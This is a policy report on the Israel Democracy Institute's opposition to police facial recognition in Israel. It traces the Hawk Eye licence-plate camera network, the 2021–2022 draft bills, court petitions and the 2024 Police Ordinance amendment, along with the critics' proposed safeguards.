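# The Israel Democracy Institute on facial recognition and police camera surveillance in Israel

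## The institute, the cameras and the missing legal authority

The Israel Democracy Institute (IDI) is an independent research institute in Jerusalem that submits opinions on bills to government ministries and to the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Since 2021 Israeli governments have tried to give the police legal authority to use cameras that read licence plates and cameras that recognise faces in public places. The police already run a national network of licence plate cameras called Hawk Eye (Ayin HaNetz in Hebrew, sometimes translated as "Eagle Eye"). IDI has opposed the facial recognition proposals in written opinions and in public.

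The dispute is about both privacy and the police's use of a surveillance system before any statute authorized it. The police began installing Hawk Eye on the roads in 2013 and were still running it without a statute eight years later. By then, detectives were using it in robbery, weapons and murder cases. When legislators took up the subject in 2021, they had to decide whether to approve, restrict or shut down a tool already in daily use. The same package included a proposal to add facial recognition.

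### The institute and its two authors

The Israel Democracy Institute (IDI) is a registered non-profit that dates from 1991 and calls itself a non-partisan "think-and-do tank". Its *Research, Data & Institutional Guide* (2026) lists five research centres and a standing collection of legal opinions for the government and Knesset committees. Most of the donors IDI names are American. Its published list of supporters begins with the Marcus Foundation and includes Joan and Irwin Jacobs and the Schusterman and Davidson foundations. In its brochure, IDI (2022) also thanked the Konrad Adenauer Stiftung, a German political foundation, and Mifal Ha'Pais, Israel's national lottery.

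The institute has no vote in lawmaking, so its influence depends on access. Its researchers write opinions, attend committee meetings and talk to the officials who draft bills. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Annual Report* for 2025, they took part in many discussions of the National Security Committee, the Knesset committee that handles police bills. They also founded a forum for senior police commanders, so the institute is not a consistent opponent of the police. The institute credits its committee work with an amendment to a counterterrorism bill that requires senior approval before certain police investigations begin, but this is its own account, and the amendment may have had other causes.

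Two researchers at the Israel Democracy Institute (IDI) wrote the camera opinions. One of them, Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler, is a senior fellow with a doctorate in law who heads the programme Democracy in the Digital Age, previously called Democracy in the Information Age in English. According to her IDI biography page, in 2018–2019 she led a team from government, industry, academia and civil society that drafted a new privacy law for Israel.

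Her co-author, the lawyer Amir Cahane, worked on the surveillance of communications before he turned to cameras. He has since left IDI and is a doctoral candidate, according to the Hebrew University's *Amir Cahane* page. With Yuval Shany, a professor of international law, he wrote two IDI studies, one on the regulation of online surveillance (2019) and one on its oversight (2020). Surkes reported their findings for The Times of Israel in *Israel needs new laws to limit intel services' powers to eavesdrop online*. They found that Israeli law did not address the bulk collection of online communications. It set no rules for how long agencies could store what they collected, and it let governments write the operating rules and keep them secret. Cahane and Shany wanted a ban on bulk collection except where strictly necessary, statutory limits on storage, stronger judicial review and an independent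 supervisory authority. They were concerned mainly with intelligence agencies, but their complaints apply almost unchanged to a police network that records every passing car under unpublished rules.

### What happens when a car passes a Hawk Eye camera

The police kept the workings of Hawk Eye secret, and prosecutors routinely produced privilege certificates to keep the details out of criminal trials. Much of what the public knows comes from a 2012 police tender and from officers' testimony. Lawyers for the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI) collected both in a 2021 court petition, *עתירה למתן צו על תנאי* ("petition for a conditional order"). The petition is one side's case against the police, but its description of the system rests mostly on police documents and police witnesses.

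The camera takes video and still images of each car, and the stills show the people inside. Ariel Rahamim, an officer who installed such cameras, testified in 2019 that the system produces three images of each vehicle: one of the whole car with the focus on its occupants, one centred on the plate and one of the plate alone. Licence-plate recognition (LPR) software then converts the plate into searchable text, and the system records the time and the camera's exact location.

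The system then checks the plate number against lists of wanted vehicles and, if it finds a match, shows the details to an officer on the road, who can stop the car. The lists cover stolen cars, lapsed licences, and cars whose owners are wanted for questioning or sought by a particular police unit. An officer can also enter a single number and receive the car's location in real time whenever a camera picks it up. Because an alert often concerns the car's owner, it can lead police to the wrong driver. In a 2018 police publicity film, an officer stops a lorry over a driving ban, finds that the driver is not the banned owner, and lets him go. In another case, a court awarded compensation to a driver detained because the system had flagged the car's owner as a witness in a future hearing.

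Hawk Eye sends every record to a central server at national police headquarters, where it is stored whether or not there is a match. Israel's speed and red-light cameras, by contrast, record a vehicle only when its driver commits an offence. The police did not disclose how long they keep Hawk Eye records, but in one car-theft case an officer ran a search ten months after the event.

Investigators can search this archive by plate, which returns a spreadsheet of the car's movements, or by camera and time, which returns every car that passed. Rahamim described using the second method. After finding a stolen car in the images, he looked for accomplices among the vehicles that had passed within about ten minutes of it. Across several thefts, he looked for faces and cars that recurred. Shimi Ben Shitrit, an investigator in Beersheba, told a court in 2020 that he needed no authorisation for such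 a search because the system was open to him. He would generally have needed a court order to get the location history of a suspect's phone.

The petitioners had no Israeli figure for how often Hawk Eye's plate checks find anyone. They cited a 2013 survey by the American Civil Liberties Union, in which between 0.01 and 0.3 per cent of plate readings produced an alert, and assumed that Israel's rate was similar. It may be, but the police also value the system's archive for solving crimes months later, and an alert rate does not measure that.

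### From plates to faces

Facial recognition software has to create an identifier from a person's face, whereas a licence plate already carries a number that the state issued so that officials could look it up. Roy Goldschmidt (2020) explained the process in *השימוש בטכנולוגיות זיהוי וניטור במרחב הציבורי* ("The use of identification and monitoring technologies in public space"), which the Knesset's research centre prepared for the parliament's science committee. The software finds a face in a picture, measures features such as the distance between the eyes, and produces a template that it can compare with others. Verification compares a face with one stored picture, as when someone unlocks a phone with their face, while identification compares it with many.

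Two pictures of the same person never give identical templates, because light, angle and age change. The comparison therefore produces a similarity score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the system reports a match. Lowering the threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more strangers. Even with a high threshold, most alerts can be false when the crowd is large. If a station camera sees 100,000 faces a day and wrongly matches one innocent passer-by in 10,000, it produces ten false alerts daily. If it also correctly matches one person on the watchlist (the list of faces the police are looking for), ten of that day's eleven alerts are still false. An officer can check a misread plate by looking at the car, but usually has to stop somebody to check a doubtful face match.

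Goldschmidt cited NIST, the American standards institute, as reporting that facial recognition error rates fell a hundredfold over a decade. But officials at Israel's cyber directorate told him that errors are still more common in public places, where lighting and image quality vary, than in comparisons of photographs taken under controlled conditions.

Police can use facial recognition live or after the fact. Live recognition compares each passing face with a watchlist, much as Hawk Eye's alerts work for number plates. After-the-fact matching either searches a database of known faces for a person in a stored picture, say from a robbery, or searches old footage for a known face. After-the-fact matching may need no new cameras. Hawk Eye already stored pictures of drivers and passengers, and the police already received a full daily copy of the Transport Ministry's driving-licence photographs,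 as Goldschmidt noted from a State Comptroller's report. In 2005 a deputy attorney general recommended a statute to govern that photograph database, but there was still none in August 2019.

It is unclear whether the police were matching faces by computer in 2020. The petitioners wrote that Hawk Eye could identify people in cars, but the testimony they attached shows only that a person could recognise a face in its images. Goldschmidt received inconsistent answers. No organisation said that its own staff used facial recognition, but an official of the Privacy Protection Authority said that the police and the defence establishment used it in various ways. The police sent a general reply and asked him not to publish it.

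In *Biometric and Facial Recognition Bill*, Shwartz-Altshuler and Cahane rest much of their case on what they call the "vast qualitative gap" between identifying a plate and identifying a face. This is a strong point, since several people may share a car, and a driver who wants to avoid the cameras can take a bus. But the gap narrows as plate records accumulate, because a long enough series of readings shows where a person sleeps, worships and sees a doctor. Hawk Eye was collecting these records for everyone.

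### A decade without a statute

The police published their tender in 2012 and started a pilot in the Sharon area the following year. In 2015 the Deputy Attorney General instructed the authorities to draft a law authorising the system, according to the Association for Civil Rights in Israel's *Police Use Eagle Eye Surveillance System to Track Drivers*. No law followed, and the network kept growing. Plate-reading cameras covered the entrances to Jerusalem by 2017, and Hawk Eye was working in the southern district by 2018. The Public Security Ministry helped pay for another 63 plate-reading cameras in rural councils, and some cameras in those communities also sent data to Hawk Eye.

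The news site Walla reported on the cameras in January 2019 and on the secret database of people's movements in May 2020, and the investigative outlet Shomrim followed with its own report that July. By then, Hawk Eye images were appearing in criminal files, and a Jerusalem traffic judge had written in June 2020 that the lack of any legislation was problematic. When ACRI filed a freedom of information request, the police refused to confirm or deny that Hawk Eye read licence plates. In September they defended the system's legality, writing that Justice Ministry officials had approved operational use in view of section 19 of the Privacy Protection Law while work on a legislative amendment continued. Section 19 exempts security bodies from liability for reasonable acts in the course of their duties.

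That was a weak legal basis under Israeli constitutional law. Israel has no single written constitution, but its Basic Laws serve much of the same purpose, and Basic Law: Human Dignity and Liberty protects privacy. Under section 8, the limitations clause, the state may infringe a protected right only by a law or under explicit authority in a law. The law must fit the values of the state, serve a proper purpose and infringe the right no more than necessary. Judges call the last condition proportionality and divide it into three tests: the measure must advance its purpose, no less harmful measure may achieve that purpose as well, and the benefit must justify the harm.

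A court first looks for a statute that grants the power and then weighs its contents, and the police had a weak case on the first point. The Supreme Court had already required authority that is clear, detailed and explicit in primary legislation. On 25 January 2021 it ruled against officers who asked people for identity cards and then ran their details through police databases. The judges held that section 19 only blocks claims under the privacy law and gives the police no general licence to infringe the constitutional right. They added that a power does not become lawful because it helps the police. The Knesset had also legislated in detail for a single traffic violation. When it let local authorities film cars in bus lanes in 2015, it specified the offences, the training of staff and the limits on linking databases.

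On 28 January 2021, three days after the identity-card ruling, the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI) and Privacy Israel, a new association of privacy scholars and former officials, petitioned the Supreme Court to make the police stop using Hawk Eye and delete the data it had collected (HCJ 641/21). Their brief quoted a 2012 IDI study by Shwartz Altshuler on the loss of privacy. ACRI also argued that no statute could make the system lawful, because recording every journey for undefined future purposes is disproportionate in itself. The petitioners needed this second argument because, if they won only on the lack of legal authority, the government could pass a law to provide it.

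At the hearing on 27 May 2021, the Chief Justice said that the system undeniably infringed privacy and that the police could not run it under their general powers. The judges criticised the lack of progress since 2015 and, according to the Association for Civil Rights in Israel, gave the state 45 days to publish a draft bill for public comment, so that the Knesset could decide.

A ministry first publishes a draft bill, called a memorandum, and revises it after receiving comments. The Ministerial Committee for Legislation then decides whether the government will back the bill. Dana Blander and Chen Friedberg of the Israel Democracy Institute call that committee a powerful force behind legislation, though its approval does not make a bill law. In the Knesset, the full house votes on a first reading, a committee works through the text, and the full house votes again on the clauses (second reading)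 and on the whole bill (third reading). Police bills go to the National Security Committee, where outside bodies such as IDI can speak and members can rewrite clauses. A statute may also leave details to regulations, which the minister drafts. For police cameras, the same committee approves those regulations. If an election is held before a bill passes its first reading, the bill lapses with the outgoing Knesset.

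The government published its memorandum on 8 July 2021, three days before the deadline. It covered facial recognition systems as well as the plate readers that had prompted the court case.

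## The draft bills of 2021 and 2022 and the institute's opinion

The memorandum of 8 July 2021 would have added a chapter on "special photography systems" to the Police Ordinance, the statute that governs the police. It defined these as systems that photograph an object or a person and identify it by comparing the picture with a database. The same rules would therefore have covered both licence-plate readers and facial recognition cameras. According to ACRI's *"Surveillance Law" Memorandum*, the Minister of Public Security could have added other surveillance systems later without telling the public or the Knesset.

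### The powers in the two drafts

The 2021 draft, which Israel National News quoted at the time, would have let the police install a system for five purposes: to prevent offences that might endanger people, the public or the state; to investigate patterns of felony (in Israel, an offence that carries more than three years in prison) and find the offenders; to avert serious harm to people or property; to find missing people; and to enforce restraining orders and bans on entering public places. A police officer, not a judge, would have approved each camera. The draft left the storage and use of the data to later regulations, which ministers would write and a Knesset committee would approve.

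The police could also pass data to other public bodies that needed it for their duties. These could include the Military Intelligence Directorate and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, according to Biometric Update's *Police in Israel want greater freedom to use facial recognition*.

The worst flaw in the 2021 text was that it let the police use the pictures for far more than the reasons that justified the camera. The Privacy Protection Authority (2021), the state's privacy regulator, pointed this out in a clause-by-clause review that August. Once a camera was installed, the police could use its records to find and prosecute offenders, however minor the offence. They could install a camera because they feared a shooting and later search its records for a shoplifter. Another clause exempted the use of the systems in an "investigation" from the chapter's limits. The Authority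 warned that this might cover every stage of every inquiry, which would leave the limits with little effect.

The government's legislation website received more than 5,600 public comments, Omer Kabir (2023) reported in Calcalist. A revised version followed in April 2022. It allowed the police to use facial recognition cameras to prevent, thwart or detect "serious crimes", meaning offences punishable by more than seven years in prison plus any offences listed in a fourth appendix. Shwartz-Altshuler and Cahane noticed that the appendix was missing. Seven years is a much higher bar than the felony threshold of 2021, but without the appendix nobody could tell how many lesser offences would also be included. In the Privacy Protection Authority's comments on the 2021 draft, the fourth appendix is a list of camera systems, so the drafters may have changed its purpose and never written the new version.

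Much of the rest remained. The police could still use the cameras, which could be fixed or portable, to enforce restraining orders and entry bans. The police could also still send data to the Shin Bet and Military Intelligence, according to law.co.il's *Israeli Ministerial Committee for Legislation Authorizes Police use of Facial Recognition Technology*.

### Errors, and what better software would change

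IDI submitted an opinion on each version. The first, in July 2021, concerned the difference between identifying a licence plate and identifying a face. In the second, IDI called the new memorandum "abusive and disproportionate" and listed six general risks of police facial recognition: errors, discrimination, leaks, the depth of the information, a chilling effect on behaviour, and untargeted searches. Software that never made a mistake would eliminate only the errors and some of the discrimination.

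Shwartz-Altshuler and Cahane wrote that even the basic recognition functions are "ridden with algorithmic biases", and that more ambitious products, purported to predict violence or profile people from their behaviour, lack a proper scientific basis. Engineers can measure and reduce errors in matching a face to a photograph, because each match is either right or wrong. But a camera meant to detect a violent temperament may have nothing valid to measure, and more training data would not fix that.

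The Privacy Protection Authority supported the bias complaint with a 2018 test by the American Civil Liberties Union. Amazon's Rekognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with photographs of people under arrest, and the errors fell disproportionately on people of colour. The test covered only one product, and error rates in the field had already fallen steeply by then. Still, the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests tied to false matches by March 2026, mostly of Black people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. One of those arrested, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit.

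Nine cases is a small number for a country of that size, though it leaves out every case that never came to light. It is also little guide to the error rate, because nobody has compared it with the number of searches. The cases do show that a false match can put an innocent person in prison when investigators trust it too much. IDI's sentence about bias is too sweeping as a description of every current product, but it is a fair warning about a bill that would have authorised an unnamed product and that, by IDI's account, was drafted without regard to the research on bias.

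In a large crowd, the balance between false and true alerts shifts quickly as the software improves. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 10,000 people pass a camera and 5 of them are on the police watchlist. The software detects 90% of the wanted people, which gives 4.5 true alerts on average. It also wrongly matches 0.1% of the other 9,995, which gives about 10 false ones. So an officer who receives an alert has roughly a 31% chance of stopping the right person. The result depends heavily on the false match rate:

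| False match rate | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 4.5 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 4.5 | 82% |

Michael Birnhack, a law professor at Tel Aviv University, told Kabir that 99% accuracy still means ten misidentified people in every thousand, which is the case in the top row. The best answer to him is the bottom row, where the false match rate is one in 10,000. If the police can reach that rate, most alerts in this crowd are right, and an officer can clear up the one false alert in a few minutes by checking an identity card.

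The false match rate depends on the length of the watchlist as well as on the software, because the system compares each passer-by with every face on the list. If the software confuses two strangers once in a million comparisons, a list of 1,000 faces gives a false match rate of about 0.1% per passer-by. A list of 10,000 gives about 1%, as in the top row of the table. A supplier's accuracy figure therefore means little until somebody decides who may go on the list, which is a question for the law.

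The average can also hide differences in how often the software misidentifies people from different groups. Suppose a fifth of the same crowd belongs to a minority, and the software wrongly matches 0.5% of its members but only 0.1% of everyone else. About 10 of the 18 false alerts would then involve members of that minority.

### Objections that would survive perfect software

Facial recognition can lead to discrimination even when every match is correct, because the police choose where to put cameras and whose faces to look for. If they watch some neighbourhoods more than others, they will catch more offenders there. Shwartz-Altshuler and Cahane similarly argued that a system trained on records of biased policing is likely to send the police back to the same minorities. Their argument applies more clearly to software that predicts crime than to software that matches faces. With face matching,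 the risk comes mainly from where the cameras are placed and who is on the watchlist, and neither draft bill gave those decisions to anyone outside the police.

IDI also warned that misuse by officials or a leak could expose an extremely sensitive database. The Privacy Protection Authority explained that the damage from stolen facial data is irreversible because people can replace a password but not a face. Part of this risk existed before either bill, since the police already held a copy of the country's driving-licence photographs, but the bills would have added a record of where the people photographed had been.

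IDI made the argument about depth of information less convincingly than the Authority did. IDI wrote in its opinion that such systems could analyse moods and sexual orientation, but also that software which reads behaviour has no proper scientific basis. Both can be true, but then the danger is that the police act on a bad guess about someone. The Authority's version relies only on identifying people. A camera that recognises people outside a clinic, a party office, a place of worship or an LGBT meeting place gives the police a great deal of information about them just by recording who came.

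The chilling effect is also supposed to work this way, with people staying away from demonstrations, or from a doctor, because they think the police may be recording them. The Authority added that the cameras need not cover the whole country to have this effect, because people who know that cameras exist but not where they are may assume they are everywhere. The mechanism is plausible, but neither body offered a measurement of how many people would change their behaviour.

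IDI tied the fear to the clause on enforcing orders that bar people from certain places. Enforcing an order that bars one person from a city square means scanning everyone there, including demonstrators. The clause also had defensible uses, such as using a camera outside a threatened woman's home to look only for the violent man who threatened her. The drafts put both cases under the same heading, and the Authority asked the government to define exactly which bans and orders it meant.

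Most of the other objections depend on the objection to what IDI called "black" searches, the general collection of data with no target. The Authority thought the 2021 draft would set a precedent by letting the police obtain the location of anybody a camera had recorded, including people who were under no suspicion at the time. It wrote that until then only the Shin Bet had comparable powers, and only for narrow security purposes.

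The police have a serious argument for keeping an archive. Nobody knows before a murder whose movements will matter after it, so an archive is useful because it includes people who were not suspects. But the police do not need records of everyone to receive live alerts about wanted people. A law could let cameras check faces against a short list and delete every face that does not match. The police would lose the archive, but this would remove most of the untargeted collection and much of the danger from leaks. It would do less to reduce the chilling effect, because demonstrators cannot see whether the police have deleted anything.

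### Faults in the text and the safeguards on offer

Besides the general risks, Shwartz-Altshuler and Cahane found four kinds of fault in the 2022 draft. The first was the lack of evidence that the police needed facial recognition or that it worked. This matters legally as well as politically, because a court could not apply the proportionality tests without such evidence. Detectives could cite robberies and murders in which Hawk Eye had helped, but those cases only supported the use of plate readers. Nobody had produced similar evidence for facial recognition, and covering both technologies in one bill made that easy to overlook.

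They also thought the drafters misunderstood the technology. The 2022 text sorted data into three classes: biometric identification in real time, data not identified in real time but kept for "biometric" purposes, and data not identified in real time and kept for other purposes. IDI's English summary does not describe the mistake, but one problem is that ordinary footage becomes biometric data as soon as somebody runs recognition software on it, which can happen months later. A rule that depends on why the police kept a recording gives weak protection if they can later use it for another purpose.

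The other two faults were vagueness and weak oversight. Besides the missing appendix, the draft did not distinguish between preventing crime, investigating it, doing research and predicting where it will happen. Those uses need different data. An investigator may need one person's movements on one evening, while a predictive system needs many people's movements over a long time. IDI also called the oversight mechanisms inadequate for such sensitive data.

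The English summary of the opinion contains these criticisms but does not explicitly list safeguards. Some remedies can be inferred from the criticisms: publishing evidence of need, completing the list of offences, writing separate rules for each use, and strengthening supervision. IDI may not have accepted the bill even with all of these changes. Its summary also cites a Western trend towards prohibiting police use of facial recognition, which suggests that IDI wanted it removed from the bill altogether.

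The Privacy Protection Authority made many explicit proposals. It wanted a separate statute for facial recognition, with all the substantive rules in the law rather than in regulations. A person or body independent of the police, such as a retired judge or a public committee, would decide where cameras went. Before installing any system, the police would study its effect on privacy at that location, including the effect on minors and on nearby places such as abortion clinics. An operating plan would limit the area covered, the image resolution and the hours of use. By default, signs would identify the type of system and its operator.

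The Authority wanted the police to use the pictures only for the purposes that had justified the camera or, failing that, to get a court's approval before using them for lesser offences. It also wanted the statute to set a maximum storage period. The police would keep footage from portable cameras only very briefly or not at all, because such cameras record so much by accident. Researchers would receive only fully anonymised data. The police would report to a Knesset committee every year on how they had used each type of system.

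The Israel Tech Policy Institute's *ITPI Comments on the draft bill to authorize law enforcement's use* overlap with much of this. They call for separate rules and a risk assessment for each technology, a court order before use, and a duty to delete accumulated data. They also propose that a match never be the only evidence against someone. That rule directly addresses wrongful convictions, which better software cannot do, although a false match could still lead to an arrest.

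ACRI took the strictest position, saying that the law should not permit police facial recognition in public space at all. It also objected to the joint bill on tactical grounds, arguing that facial recognition was so controversial that it would delay the legislation and leave Hawk Eye operating outside the law in the meantime.

The two state bodies in the debate, the Privacy Protection Authority and the National Cyber Directorate, are harder to classify. law.co.il describes both as opponents of facial recognition in public areas. The Authority objected to this bill, but it also explained in its comments what a better one might look like. According to Ravia and Hammer, the Cyber Directorate's opinion, which was not specifically about the police, called for comprehensive regulation based on principles such as proportionality and data minimisation. Neither position amounts to a call for a permanent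 ban. Both agencies agreed with the three private organisations that facial recognition needed much stricter rules than the government was offering.

### The ministers' vote

The Ministerial Committee for Legislation approved the bill on 8 May 2022. Gideon Sa'ar, then justice minister, chaired the meeting and voted in favour, although the Privacy Protection Authority is part of his ministry. He had previously opposed facial recognition cameras, according to Israel365 News' *Knesset Committee greenlights police usage of facial recognition software* (2022). He now spoke of a national mission to identify more people with technology, with oversight, and called this a worldwide trend.

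Pnina Tamano-Shata, the immigration minister, cast the only vote against. She argued that if an officer could put a biometric camera in any neighbourhood, the police would over-enforce the law against particular populations. She asked how they would decide which areas were prone to serious crime, and "Who will oversee the police?" Tamano-Shata, who was born in Ethiopia, also said that the cameras are bad at telling dark-skinned people apart and would lead to needless arrests (Jewish Press, 2022). Better software may weaken her point about accuracy, but it will not resolve her concern about who chooses the neighbourhoods.

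Sa'ar answered that privacy mattered less when the subject was terrorism, and added, "It's a public space." His defence would have been reasonable if the bill had allowed only a live search for a short list of terror suspects. But the bill also covered missing people and restraining orders, and searching for terrorists by camera requires scanning everyone else too. The system would raise privacy concerns even in a public space, because it could identify the people in a crowd and keep a list of them, whereas a police officer watching the same crowd would forget most of it.

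When the vote took place, Israelis had recently learned that the police had used the spyware Pegasus against people, including some not suspected of any crime. Critics of the bill, which relied on the police to supervise themselves, said this had damaged trust in the police, according to Israel National News.

The committee's approval allowed the bill to go to the Knesset, but the governing coalition was collapsing. Kabir reported that the bill stopped advancing when the Knesset dissolved at the end of June. A year after the first memorandum, Hawk Eye was still running without a statute, the risk ACRI had raised about the joint bill.

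## The licence-plate camera law of 2024 and its challenge in court

On 11 January 2022 the Supreme Court issued a conditional order giving the police 90 days to explain why they could run the Hawk Eye system without explicit statutory authority. Such an order shifts the burden of argument to the state but is not a final ruling. According to ACRI, after another hearing on 2 November 2022 the judges gave the state more time to legislate and asked for an update by 2 March 2023.

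### Plates first, faces later

In 2023 the government separated licence-plate cameras from facial recognition, which its earlier drafts had combined. The National Security Committee continued work on the plate cameras, and facial recognition moved to a separate bill. law.co.il's *Israeli Parliament Affirms Use of Vehicle Tracking System by Police* (2024) noted that the Knesset then passed the plate law as Amendment 40 to the Police Ordinance, without the original bill's provisions on biometric identification.

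The amendment, which begins at section 10A of the Ordinance, covers camera systems that identify an "object", such as a number plate. *הצעת חוק לתיקון פקודת המשטרה (מערכת צילום ביומטרית)* (2025) ("Bill to amend the Police Ordinance (biometric photography system)"), proposed by the committee's chairman, Zvika Fogel, would add "a person or" to the definition of a real-time alert. That addition would be unnecessary if the 2024 law already covered faces.

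The split matches the distinction Shwartz-Altshuler and Cahane had drawn for IDI between identifying an object and identifying a face. IDI did not necessarily cause it, since the Privacy Protection Authority and ACRI had also objected to combining the two. The court's deadlines concerned only plates, which probably gave ministers reason enough to drop face identification, the part that was slowing them down.

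It is not known whether IDI played any part in this law. No IDI submission on the plate bill has been found, nor any record of its researchers speaking when the committee discussed the bill and its regulations in 2023 and 2024. IDI says its researchers took part in many of the committee's discussions, but that statement is about 2025.

Two researchers from the Tachlith Institute, Tal Mimran and Eden Farber, did comment publicly, in The Jerusalem Post in 2023. They noted that police had just used Hawk Eye at a demonstration for the first time, during the mass protests against the government's judicial overhaul. They called the bill an important step but saw no clear reason to use the system at protests while the Knesset was still writing the rules. They asked the police to commit to the proposed limits immediately.

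### The powers in the law

The amendment came into force on 8 January 2024, according to a Knesset (2024) press release. It lets the police install and operate the cameras for four purposes:

- to prevent, detect or investigate criminal offences;
- to prevent serious harm to people or property when the threat is imminent;
- to find missing people whose welfare is in doubt;
- to enforce restraining orders and bans on entering public places.

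The list is close to the one in the 2021 draft. It also reaches well below serious crime, since the law covers many misdemeanours.

The statute caps storage at two years for records from fixed cameras and one year for records from mobile ones. It left much of the detail to regulations, which the minister had to bring to the committee within six months. He had not done so by the end of July 2024. On 20 August ACRI filed a second petition, this time against the law itself, and asked the court to freeze Hawk Eye in the meantime. The committee approved the regulations on 18 September by three votes to one.

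The National Security Ministry's draft *Police Ordinance Regulations* (2024) set both storage periods at the maximum, though the committee may have changed details of the draft before the vote. The ministry reasoned that plate records are less sensitive than some other camera data and that investigators need them. It added that officials were still considering different periods for some purposes.

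After six months, or three for mobile cameras, the system would automatically separate records from newer ones, and the log of any search in them would have to include the name of the official who approved it. The officer who once searched the archive ten months after a car theft would have needed that approval. At the end of the storage period, the system would delete all records except investigation material.

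For newer records, officers whose jobs give them access could search directly. The police would log the officer's name and role, the time, the type of search, its purpose and any case number, and keep the log for at least five years. They would also log each addition to a real-time alert list, with the approving official and the length of the alert. But police procedures, rather than the regulations, would determine who gets access and how a car is added to an alert list. A senior officer or a deputy would check compliance at least twice a year.

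Other public bodies could also ask for the data. For a standing transfer, which could last up to five years, an authorised officer would have to weigh the harm to privacy and check that the recipient protected the data as well as the police do. The defence minister had to consent to the rules for one class of recipient, which suggests that defence bodies could receive the data.

The draft required the cameras to identify at least 95% of plates correctly, by day and night and in changing weather. Misread plates cause fewer false alerts than the arithmetic of facial recognition might suggest, because most wrong numbers are not on any list. Suppose 100,000 cars pass and 100 of them are on an alert list. At 95% accuracy, the cameras catch about 95 of the listed cars. They also misread about 5,000 others, and if a misread number is as likely as any other to be listed, around 5 of those set off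 a false alert. About 95% of alerts are therefore correct, and the officer can identify the false ones by looking at the plate.

These mistakes affect the archive more. The same 5,000 misreadings would leave 5,000 wrong entries, some placing a real car where it never was. An investigator who opens the stored picture should notice the error, but one who works only from the spreadsheet may not. Under the draft, the police would test accuracy every six months and keep the method and results secret, so a defence lawyer could not easily find out how often such errors occur.

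### What the critics had asked for

On 29 May 2023 ACRI sent the committee a list of demands, which it summarised in *The Surveillance Law* (2023). The Knesset accepted almost none of them.

| ACRI's demand | The 2024 law and draft regulations |
|---|---|
| No database: keep only the data of listed suspects, for live alerts | The police store records of every passing car |
| Delete innocent drivers' data immediately and automatically | Deletion is automatic, but after one or two years |
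| Require a court order for live tracking, except in cases such as saving a life | Police officers approve alerts |
| Limit live tracking to severe offences and traffic violations, and never use it on lawful protesters | The purposes include many misdemeanours and bans on entering public places |
| Require a court order to search past movements | No court order; internal approval for older records |
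| Delete captured information and exclude it from evidence | The police may keep investigation material after the deadline |
| Put crucial rules in the statute | The statute sets purposes and maximum storage periods; regulations and unpublished police procedures hold much of the rest |

The first two demands matter most, because they would have limited Hawk Eye to live alerts, with no archive. If the Knesset had accepted them, the fifth would hardly have been needed. After deciding to keep the archive, the Knesset could still have required a judge's approval for access, but it chose internal approval instead.

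IDI's earlier opinions were about facial recognition, so they are an imperfect measure of a law on licence plates. The law does keep faces out, which was IDI's main wish, but it does less to address IDI's other objections. The government could cite crimes that Hawk Eye had helped to solve as evidence of need, but the duty to report figures on the system's use began only with the law. In 2022 IDI had also objected to the lack of a list of offences and to the mixing of crime prevention, investigation and research. The new law covers even relatively minor offences, and it allows searches for "patterns" of offending, a category loose enough to mix those uses again.

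IDI had called oversight inadequate. The law added an annual report to the committee and the regulations added internal checks, but no outside body approves a camera, an alert or a search. The law also allowed the untargeted collection that IDI had called "black" searches to continue, authorising it for cars. IDI had objected to such collection in the case of faces.

Hawk Eye's pictures still show faces, even though the law leaves them out. The amendment gives the police no authority to run facial recognition software on those images, but if a later law did, they could search up to two years of photographs.

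### The security case

Fogel, a member of the far-right Otzma Yehudit party, told the committee that the regulations' only purpose was to save lives and that he would not let the cameras harm citizens' privacy. The law also had support outside the governing coalition. Meirav Ben Ari of the opposition party Yesh Atid supported Fogel, saying that the previous Knesset had already prepared the law and that the police needed professional tools in a country "stricken by crime".

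Gilad Kariv of the Labour party agreed on the need to fight crime but thought the regulations disproportionate. He complained that the ministry had left out many of the Privacy Protection Authority's comments, and warned that public trust would fall as politicians put more pressure on the police. He was glad to have it on record that the system was only for identifying number plates. The Knesset's account of the meeting supports him on at least one point, since saving lives is a good description of searching for a kidnapper's car but not of enforcing an order that bars someone from a public square.

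For years the police refused to release data about their cameras on the ground that disclosure would undermine deterrence, Shomrim's *Revealed* reported in February 2026. This is a fair reason to hide where the cameras are, since a burglar who knows the gaps can drive through them, but a poor reason to hide how many there are. If uncertainty about the cameras deters burglars, it can also deter demonstrators.

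The Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a research institute in Tel Aviv, has published a fuller version of the security case. In *מעקב טכנולוגי בדמוקרטיות* ("Technological surveillance in democracies"), Amit Cohen (2026) compared Hawk Eye with the cameras of Flock Safety, an American company that supplies police forces, towns and private neighbourhoods. Both systems can raise an alert when a car linked to an attack, a kidnapping or a serious crime passes, shorten the search for it and connect crime scenes. Because one national force controls Israel's network, the police can also follow a threat quickly across local boundaries.

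In the United States each authority decides whether to buy the cameras and whether to share its data. That avoids a single state-run centre, but investigators can still search across many states without uniform supervision. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, analysed more than 12 million searches by about 3,900 agencies. It found that over 50 agencies ran hundreds of searches connected with protests in 2025. Some officers were looking for a car suspected in a threat or an assault on demonstrators, but in many other cases the officer entered only "protest", or the name of the demonstration, as the reason.

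These searches show why the logs matter and why it matters who reads them, although they do not prove that Israeli officers run similar ones. The American group could find the pattern because it had the search records, whereas under the Israeli draft the police inspect their own logs.

Cohen did not want Israel to give the system up. He made five recommendations:

- match the amount of data collected to the operational need;
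- allow wider use for terrorism or a life in danger than for routine offences;
- log every search and publish totals, including cases of misuse;
- treat the archive as a target for hackers and shorten its storage;
- forbid some uses outright.

The first is close to ACRI's position, since Cohen argued that spotting a wanted car in real time does not necessarily require storing every other driver's movements for long. The third addresses the police's concern about deterrence, because totals reveal neither camera locations nor investigative methods.

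His fourth recommendation is the most useful, because the case for it does not depend on how much one values privacy. A foreign intelligence service that stole the archive could learn the routines of army officers and the staff of sensitive sites. Keeping records for less time would make the archive less useful to detectives but would reduce the amount of data that could be stolen.

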